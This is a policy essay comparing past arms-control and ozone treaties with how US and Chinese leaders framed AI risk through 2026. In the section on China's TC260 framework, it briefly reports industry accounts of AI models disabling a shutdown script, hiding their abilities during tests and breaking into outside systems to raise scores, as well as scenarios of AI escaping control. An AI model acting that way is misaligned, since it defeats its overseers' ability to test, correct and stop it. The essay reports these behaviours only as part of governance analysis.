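Substitutes made this easier. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. American companies were already subject to the spray-can ban and preferred limits that also bound their European competitors. British and French producers resisted deep cuts, and some Europeans suspected the Americans had substitutes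 ready to sell.

The low cost was thus partly a result of regulation. In 1980, replacing CFCs in refrigerators would have seemed expensive, because the companies that could have found substitutes had little reason to look for them.

To discourage countries from staying outside the treaty, members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose much of its market. Cheating posed little military danger, because a government could not use secretly made CFCs to attack its neighbours.

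Leaders probably did not treat ozone loss as a threat to humanity's survival. Losing the whole layer would have been catastrophic, but officials forecast a loss of a few per cent and many more cases of skin cancer. Some of President Ronald Reagan's officials opposed strict limits, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. His economic advisers helped to settle the argument with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which did not require a state of emergency. They calculated that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of the cuts.

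The original protocol was too weak, since halving CFC use would still have let chlorine build up in the atmosphere. It worked because governments had agreed to review the science regularly and tighten the limits. By 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to end CFC production by 1996, and a fund to help poorer countries with the cost had brought in China and India. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, later traced largely to eastern China, and these fell after the discovery became public. Many early substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Even so, in a 2022 assessment scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

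### Comparing the cases

The table applies the tests set out earlier to each case.

| Condition | Atomic energy, 1942–46 | Biological weapons, 1968–72 | Ozone layer, 1974–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among leaderships | Partly met: Truman endorsed the warning, but Stalin prepared to compete | Partly met: Nixon warned Americans, while Soviet leaders spoke mainly to foreign audiences | Partly met: leaders accepted that the harm was global but rarely called it a threat to survival |
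| Scientific certainty | Partly met: experts agreed that bombs could destroy cities but not that they threatened humanity's survival | Met: experts from both blocs agreed that the effects would be grave | Partly met: most accepted the theory, but its scale and the cause of the Antarctic hole were in dispute |
| Imminence | Partly met: Hiroshima showed the harm, but officials disagreed about when rivals would have bombs | Not met: governments did not expect a major attack soon | Partly met: the hole was visible, but most harm lay decades away |
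| Low cost of countermeasures | Not met: each side would have given up a weapon it considered vital | Partly met: the ban cost Washington little, but Moscow still wanted the weapons | Met: substitutes were available or a few years away |
| Stable strategic relations | Partly met: talks continued while trust collapsed | Met: the superpowers had rough nuclear parity and had begun arms talks | Met by 1987, though not earlier in the decade |
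| Shock events | Partly met: everyone knew what had destroyed two cities, but Stalin responded by building a bomb | Partly met: the accident in Utah alarmed only Americans | Partly met: the hole alarmed governments before they knew its cause |
| Outcome | No agreement, followed by an arms race | A treaty, followed by large-scale Soviet cheating | Binding cuts, which governments later strengthened |

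Four of the conditions do little to distinguish the successes from the failures. Agreement and shock events each receive the same score in every case. Scientific certainty was no greater for ozone than for the bomb, and biological weapons led to a treaty even though they were the least imminent of the three dangers. The result for agreement fits poorly with Sears's explanation, which centres on consensus among the great powers, though cases that both score "partly met" can still differ greatly. For example, Stalin was racing to build the bomb, whereas no leader in 1987 saw CFCs as a route to power.

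The cases differ both in how much the rivals had to give up and in how good their relations were, but these two conditions improve together, so the table can't show which mattered more. The order of events provides some evidence. Stalin ordered his crash programme in August 1945, before the worst quarrels of the early Cold War, which suggests that he wanted the bomb for what it could do and not only because diplomacy had broken down. Governments also negotiated the Vienna Convention between 1982 and 1985, when relations between the superpowers were very poor. The convention required little of them, so it is only modest evidence that rivals can cooperate in bad times if neither gives up anything it needs for its defence.

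What a government gives up therefore looks like the more important of the two, provided that it is judged separately for each government. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but they placed very different values on the weapons they were renouncing. Good relations did not remove that difference, and without inspections nobody could see it.

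What a country gives up by accepting limits can also change over time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggest that the superpowers could agree on it only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. In 1946 only one of them had the bomb, so almost any limit would have favoured one side.

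### The limits of the comparison

Three cases can't establish a general rule. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the rich history of atomic control is in some respects a single observation, because one large accident could have changed the outcome. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend studying how people made decisions during the episode and giving less weight to how it ended.

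The choice of cases also introduces a bias. Scholars remember these three because governments negotiated over them and the results were clear. Dangers that never led to negotiations are missing, and the conditions may matter differently before negotiations begin. For example, scientific certainty does not distinguish the three cases, but it might still determine which warnings governments take up.

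Hindsight affects the scores too. An observer in 1972 who knew nothing of Soviet plans would probably have scored the sacrifice required by a biological weapons ban as low for both sides. An observer in 1980 might have scored the cost of replacing CFCs as high. Much of the evidence about what governments really wanted emerged only decades later, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians still know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Anyone scoring a present-day danger lacks such evidence and is likely to misjudge what rival governments privately value.

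Finally, none of these technologies closely resembles AI. Hatz argues that comparisons can still be useful, because we can learn from why an earlier policy would not work for AI. But the differences affect the condition that best separates the cases. CFCs had no military value and mattered little even to their largest producer, and American planners thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Companies and armed forces both want advanced AI. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so it has a point at which it can stop building them. They saw no obvious stopping point for AI.

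## How leaders in Washington have described AI risk since 2023

American companies lead in AI, so the United States may have more to lose from a shared limit than its rival, as with the atomic bomb in 1946. Joe Biden, president until January 2025, and his successor, Donald Trump, both acknowledged that AI carried dangers. Following securitization theory, we can compare what they and their officials said was under threat, where they thought the threat came from, and what they proposed to do about it.

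### Two descriptions of the danger under Biden

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, directing federal agencies without a vote in Congress. In it he wrote of AI's "promise and peril", listing fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and risks to national security among the perils. The strictest rule applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that no known model had clearly passed. The company had to tell the government about the training, the model's protection against theft and the results of red-team tests. Biden imposed this rule under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

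In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden described the models of concern as those that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade "human control or oversight" through deception. Such a loss of control would endanger people in every country, whoever owned the model. But Biden did not call AI a threat to humanity's survival in the order, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release its model.

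American officials used broader language abroad. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They promised to cooperate on research and policy but agreed to no limits. In London on the same day, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". This was the clearest description of AI as a threat to all humanity from anyone so senior in Biden's government. She then asked whether it was not also existential for an old man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. She meant that present harms deserve attention too, but if any grave personal harm counts as existential, the word no longer distinguishes the dangers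 that rivals would have to tackle together.

In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, Biden presented falling behind as the main danger. He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not use AI with responsible speed. He told the agencies to adopt the most advanced models and to protect American developers from foreign spies. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small government body set up after the 2023 order, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

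Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sorted AI issues into security, economics, society and technology and did not focus mainly on existential risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He wanted the United States and China to "compete like hell" with enough guardrails to prevent conflict, and he doubted that any grand bargain could end their rivalry, which he regarded as chronic. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later told the Carnegie Endowment that a major concern was China dominating the "global AI stack", the technology from chips to finished applications.

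In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that AI must be good for all humankind and, moments later, that America, not China, must lead its development. These goals are compatible if a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to be careful and can set standards that others follow. But a rival sees such a lead as a permanent disadvantage for itself, and Biden had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to preserve America's lead. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that benefiting humankind mattered more to him than staying ahead of China.

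### From safety to dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that this ended its testing and reporting duties and signalled a lighter approach to regulation. Three days later, Trump made it national policy to sustain "America's global AI dominance".

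Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach in Paris on 11 February, at the third international summit in the series that began at Bletchley. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned instead that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, that large companies might ask for safety rules to shut out smaller competitors, and that authoritarian governments could use AI to censor and spy on people. The United States refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

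In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, based on the premise that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance". Most of its recommendations were to remove rules, build data centres and export American technology to allies. Yet officials kept much of the earlier concern about dangerous models. They wrote that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and wanted the government to test for these risks. The AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would lead the work.

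The plan also described the inner workings of advanced models as "poorly understood" and recommended research on making such systems easier to explain and control. Scientists who fear loss of control make the same observation, but the plan presented it as a problem because the armed forces could not rely on tools whose behaviour nobody could predict.

In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves enslaved to AI that China controlled. He did not deny that AI could become too dangerous, but he still framed the decision in terms of national rivalry. In the rough model of a government's choice, he was unsure about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but he put *D*, the damage from a rival's cheating,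 so high that pausing seemed reckless.

Trump's own view was less clear. In a podcast interview during the 2024 campaign, he mentioned people who say that AI "takes over the human race" but did not make clear whether he agreed with them. In the same interview, he stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump first agreed to some government testing of advanced models in the spring of 2026, weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. On 21 May he called off the signing of an executive order at short notice, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of the American lead in AI (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a smaller version on 2 June, in private and without the usual livestream. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized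 AI executive order*, this ended weeks of conflict inside the White House over how aggressively to regulate.

The main change between the draft order and the signed one was a shorter review period. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, runs classified benchmarks for these models. Companies and officials then choose which partners get early access, so that operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

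All of this is voluntary. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out that the order explicitly creates no requirement for a licence, permit or approval. Lawyers still thought it significant. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the first time the administration has directly engaged with testing advanced models before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that more substantial oversight could build on it. Scientific American saw a "fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach.

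The shift looks smaller when compared with earlier policy. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute had already reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and the Action Plan had recommended more such testing. The new features were the president's signature, the NSA's role and a fixed review period.

The White House justified the order in national terms. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, spokeswoman Liz Huston said it balanced innovation with security, "cementing America’s continued global dominance in AI and cybersecurity". The order's thirty days of access fit this purpose, because they can help American engineers repair software before criminals or foreign spies attack it. They would give much less protection against a model that people could not control, unless someone had the power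 to stop its release.

### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

Trump's language changed several times in the next few months. In September he issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). He used the term to praise existing AI, but researchers use it for a future system that far exceeds human abilities, and many of the gravest warnings about risks to humanity concern such a system.

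On 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development and more government oversight, Trump dismissed their concerns as a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In posts that day, quoted in Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that the concerns existed only because the United States was so far ahead, and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

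These posts also make a securitizing move. Trump named a threatened object (the American lead), a beneficiary (China) and people at home who were helping it. Despite using the word "hoax", he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that the technology can do harm. His disagreement with the companies was partly about whether rules or his own judgement should restrain them.

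Ten days later he received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Their remarks were the first in which the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed new guardrails. Earlier in the month he had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

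The heads of leading AI companies then signed a voluntary accord that would largely leave them to police themselves, and on 4 October Trump announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and that its members included the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. None of the six people named in these reports runs a scientific agency.

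Trump gave the force two purposes: to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of "all Americans". The second leaves room to consider harms as well as profits, and he promised to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. But both purposes concern only America and its people. His choice of an intelligence chief to lead the force also suggests that he expected the most serious problems to come from adversaries.

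Trump's party lost both the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to the introduction to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). In the interview, which aired five days later, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working with Democrats on them. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he added that he did not want regulations to leave his country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. A leader who thinks his rival has no rules will see any rule of his own as a handicap.

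On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". "Globalist" fits his record better, because it would rule out only international rules, which he had often rejected, whereas "robust" would also rule out strong laws at home and contradict what he had told CBS eleven days before. Under either version, he was telling foreign leaders that he would not accept a binding international limit.

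The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). He did not explain what the guardrails would be.

Trump went back and forth between denial and concern during these months. He had accepted some testing in June, before he called the concerns a hoax, and he spoke against regulation again after he had accepted guardrails. A series of hacks by AI agents over the summer, the approaching election and his preparations to meet Xi may explain the changes of tone. Nearly every statement mentioned the lead over China. Conflicting statements like these count somewhat toward the test set out earlier, but they fall short of telling Americans that the danger threatens everyone.

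### Security officials and Congress

Trump's security officials have worried most about who gets hold of powerful models. In May, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from GCSP, a Geneva security institute. In November, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as the two countries compete for supremacy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Pentagon has meanwhile tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, according to Newsday, so some officials have seen an American company as the source of the threat.

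A terrorist with a biological weapon would threaten both countries, so a protocol of this kind addresses a shared danger. GCSP sees it as a sign that the major powers are converging on a short list of catastrophic risks, which also includes cyberattacks, mass manipulation and systems that their operators cannot control. But the two governments would be agreeing to keep something from third parties whom neither wants to arm, which is little evidence of whether either would limit its own models.

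Members of Congress have considered the gravest AI risks but have not legislated on them. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held a series of private forums on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. In securitization terms, the senators heard a warning about human survival and responded mainly with a plan to develop the technology faster, though they also supported safety work.

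Congress has been more willing to oppose limits on regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Many senators wanted to protect children, artists or the rights of their states, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 saw AI as a threat to all humanity. But it left room for state laws that address the gravest risks. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including those involving loss of control, and New York gives them about 72 hours to report.

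Some legislators wanted much more. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal testing of the most advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. GCSP reports that the draft would define the most powerful systems by a computing threshold close to 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in the order Trump had revoked. Don Beyer, a Democratic co-chairman of the congressional AI caucus, complained that Trump's June order still allowed companies to release powerful models on their own terms, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

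Concern about AI therefore does not follow party lines closely, and neither does hostility to China. Days before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting access by Chinese companies and other adversaries to American chips in data centres abroad, including in Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. Business Standard links the rule to alleged espionage involving the chipmaker Nvidia, a scandal that had emboldened China hawks in Congress to seek stricter export controls.

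### What voters want

About 80 per cent of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation, according to Built In. This figure may overstate support for restraint because the question combines two very different subjects. Someone worried about stolen medical records would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. People may also approve of a rule without caring enough to vote for it.

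Everyday concerns about AI hurt Trump's party before the November election. Newsday describes voters who opposed new data centres and feared that AI would take jobs and undermine their children's education. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, winding road with its headlights off and accused Trump of falling asleep at the wheel. His criticism appeals to people who fear for their jobs as well as those who fear for humanity's survival.

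Voters with such worries can push a president towards domestic rules. They have less reason to demand a deal with China, since a treaty on advanced models would not remove a data centre from anyone's town. Public concern has so far given American leaders support for regulating companies, which is easier to win than support for giving up an advantage over a rival.

### Who gains from each framing

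The national framing can benefit AI companies because it lets them present any delay as helping China, and it helps them win government contracts and permission to build. Their leaders argue that democracies would be less safe if Chinese companies set the pace. The humanity framing can also benefit large companies if it leads to safety rules that only they can afford. Vance made this accusation in Paris, and it is a fair reason to examine the details of any rule a company proposes. It explains less well why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they were slowing their own development, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not need to do that.

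Chipmakers have the most to lose if either framing is applied strictly, because a shared limit on AI would reduce demand for their products and an embargo would close the Chinese market. Nvidia has argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump accepted a version of this argument and agreed to let the company sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. A president who saw Chinese AI mainly as a mortal threat would hardly have made that deal, so commercial interests can weaken the national framing as well.

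China hawks reject the deal for that reason. They argue that American chips help China's armed forces and companies catch up, and that Beijing would break any agreement it found inconvenient. They use the national security framing to justify export controls, visa limits and a refusal to take part in joint testing.

Safety advocates need to describe AI as a threat to all humanity to justify binding limits and treaties, but many have also supported export controls, hoping that a larger American lead would give developers time to be careful. Hawks want that lead for its own sake, so the two groups can both support chip controls while disagreeing about whether to use the time gained to slow down.

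The June order shows both the benefit and the drawback of using national security arguments. A warning about attacks on American infrastructure persuaded a president who had been hostile to oversight, after years of warnings about the danger to humanity had failed to. But officials built the new system around cybersecurity and gave a central role to an agency that conducts espionage. Advocates might later extend the system to cover loss of control, which would be consistent with Skadden's comment about a foundation for oversight, but sharing its classified results with Beijing would be much harder.

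### Belief, vocabulary or policy

Officials' language about AI changed more than policy did between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's officials spoke of trust, safety and catastrophic harm, while Trump's spoke of dominance and winning. Trump ended the compulsory reports, turned away from the Bletchley approach and loosened some of Biden's limits on chip exports. But he kept other limits, continued government testing and by June 2026 had a voluntary early-access system that resembled the AI Safety Institute's work in 2024.

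Officials' views of AI risk probably changed least. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's Action Plan name nearly the same dangerous capabilities, and both raise the concern that people do not fully understand or control the most advanced models. The presidents differed more. Biden publicly accepted that AI carried profound risks for humanity, whereas Trump treated such talk as exaggerated, or as a trick, until it suited him to sound more careful. But neither believed that the danger from AI itself outweighed the danger of losing to China.

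What each government was prepared to pay for is better evidence than any of these statements. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Who bore the cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China, from 2022 | American chipmakers and Chinese buyers | Preserving a military and technological lead |
| Reports on the largest models, 2023–25 | A few American developers, mainly in paperwork | Warning the government about dangerous capabilities |
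| Human control over nuclear decisions, 2024 | Almost nobody, since no agency was asking to automate them | Preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use |
| Early government access to models, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer, for up to 30 days | Protecting American infrastructure |
| Order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Anthropic and its customers | Keeping the models out of foreign hands |
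| Rule on chips in overseas data centres, November 2026 | Data centre operators in five countries and their suppliers | Denying computing power to China and other adversaries |

Both governments were willing to impose heavy costs, even on American companies, when they thought a rival would otherwise benefit. But the measures that came closest to addressing a danger to everyone cost little. Biden's reporting duty is the best candidate for an exception, because it was compulsory and he did not wait for China to do the same. The order is also defensible as a first step, since a government has to know what models can do before it can decide which to stop. But Biden never proposed the second step, a power to stop a model that failed its tests.

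Export controls might have reduced the danger to humanity by slowing some developers. If so, this was a side effect of a policy that left American developers free to go as fast as they could. From 2023 to 2026, neither administration gave up an AI capability it wanted, or offered to if China did the same, for the sake of humanity as a whole.

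## How leaders in Beijing describe AI risk, and how far the two capitals agree

Chinese leaders have described AI risk more consistently than Trump has. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that both countries were responsible for keeping AI's development "always under human control", The Business Times reported. His government had used almost the same phrase in October 2023, in a proposal for how the world should govern AI. But repeating an approved phrase does not show what Xi thinks would happen if people lost control of AI. A few Chinese writers have been blunter, including one who warned of a threat to human survival in the Communist Party's theoretical journal in November 2026.

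### Who speaks for the leadership

The Party supervises the Chinese press, so outsiders can easily mistake anything published in Beijing for policy. Xi's speeches and the decisions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, are the strongest evidence of policy. Rules from ministries and regulators come next, because companies have to follow them. An official who briefs reporters speaks for one agency, and a standards committee gives advice without legal force. Party journals are weaker evidence than any of these. Their editors would not print a view the leadership had forbidden, but they do print arguments it has not adopted.

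Scholars, executives and columnists speak for themselves. In August 2026, for example, the finance site of the web portal Sina ran Yu Huashen's column on extinction risk, *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026). Yu called runaway superintelligence one of the most urgent threats to humanity, drawing mostly on Western sources such as two research institutes at Oxford. The column is evidence that Chinese editors allow the subject, but we can't infer Xi's beliefs from it.

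### What Xi and the Politburo have said

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the Chinese government said that governing AI was a common task for all countries and would affect the future of humanity, and it asked developers to always keep AI under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before the announcement.

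Xi uses Politburo study sessions to tell senior officials what matters, so the session on AI held on 25 April 2025 is better evidence of his priorities than a speech to foreigners. He told the officials that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". But he spent more of the session on catching up, and called for a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software.

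At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked the authorities to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In China's official safety vocabulary, intrinsic risks are flaws in the technology itself, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. So Xi was probably referring to loss of control, but in terms few ordinary listeners would have understood.

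*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September talks. According to that account, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the evidence for Trump's remark comes from Chinese diplomats. In his post before the meeting, Trump had written that China also wanted to leave AI where it was.

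### Loss of control in the national safety framework

The fullest official discussion of loss of control comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260 has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The Straits Times reports that the committee wrote in September 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later, the committee added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

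The third version came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 treats parts of the danger as already present. It describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which models improve themselves, and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to raise their scores.

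A TC260 document calls for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" and for research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks. It also names innovation as the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the security risks that China faces. The document therefore frames AI risk as both a threat to humanity and a matter of national security. One day before its release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about American models solely in terms of national security.

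In May 2026 regulators turned some of this concern into more specific guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Companies would want much of this anyway, because customers will not pay for an agent that makes mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

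### The planning agency and the *Qiushi* essay

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. China had rules for particular uses of AI but no single national law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Wang promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, and said companies should promptly disclose risks and report accidents themselves.

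Most of Wang's other points concerned everyday harms and business needs. The harms he mentioned included unemployment, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Zhou Yifei's *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (2026). He also offered companies transition periods and "sandboxes", in which they can test products under relaxed rules. Sina Finance's *AI safety challenges need to be faced by all countries* (2026) quotes him calling AI safety a global challenge that no single country could solve. The web portal ifeng, in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), presented the plan as China's answer to warnings from Silicon Valley about AI escaping human control, but Wang's reported remarks only modestly support that interpretation.

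*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, which the Party's Central Committee publishes. The byline is Qing Yuan, with no post or institution. Qing Yuan writes that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks "threatening human survival" might even appear.

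Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the sentence was probably deliberate, because the journal's website republished the whole passage unchanged eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

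The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph that also covers fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls for red lines and human control but does not propose slowing down. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends that they start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it would not restrain any advanced model.

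The table lists the sources from the most to the least authoritative.

| Source | Strongest language on loss of control |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 2025–26 | AI brings unprecedented risks and must always remain under human control |
| Regulators' guidelines on agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk |
| Planning agency official, November 2026 | AI safety is a challenge that no country can solve alone |
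| TC260's framework, September 2026 | AI might outrun human control, and the authorities should guard against risks to human survival |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival |
| Columnist on Sina, August 2026 | Runaway superintelligence could cause extinction |

Sources with less authority generally use stronger language. This may be because specialists worry more than their leaders do, or because leaders everywhere avoid alarming the public about an industry they are promoting. Xi has not contradicted the warnings, and officials below him would probably not keep repeating them if they thought he objected.

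### Concern or positioning

Chinese companies trail the best American ones, so Beijing has reasons to talk about shared danger whether or not it is worried. If AI is a common problem for humanity, American export controls look selfish. China can also present itself as the responsible power, especially to poorer countries that have little say over AI. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026. Two days after Xi's visit, Trump explained why he would not cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A Chinese leader who accepted that logic would ask for openness while China was behind.

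If Beijing mainly wanted to hold back the leader in AI, however, it should have welcomed the September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. Instead, in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su described China as "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the proposal a Cold War tactic. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first. Beijing has made no comparable demand about American models, perhaps because it expects to catch up and does not want a limit that would bind it too. Positioning may still explain the complaints about export controls, but it explains the talk of human control less well.

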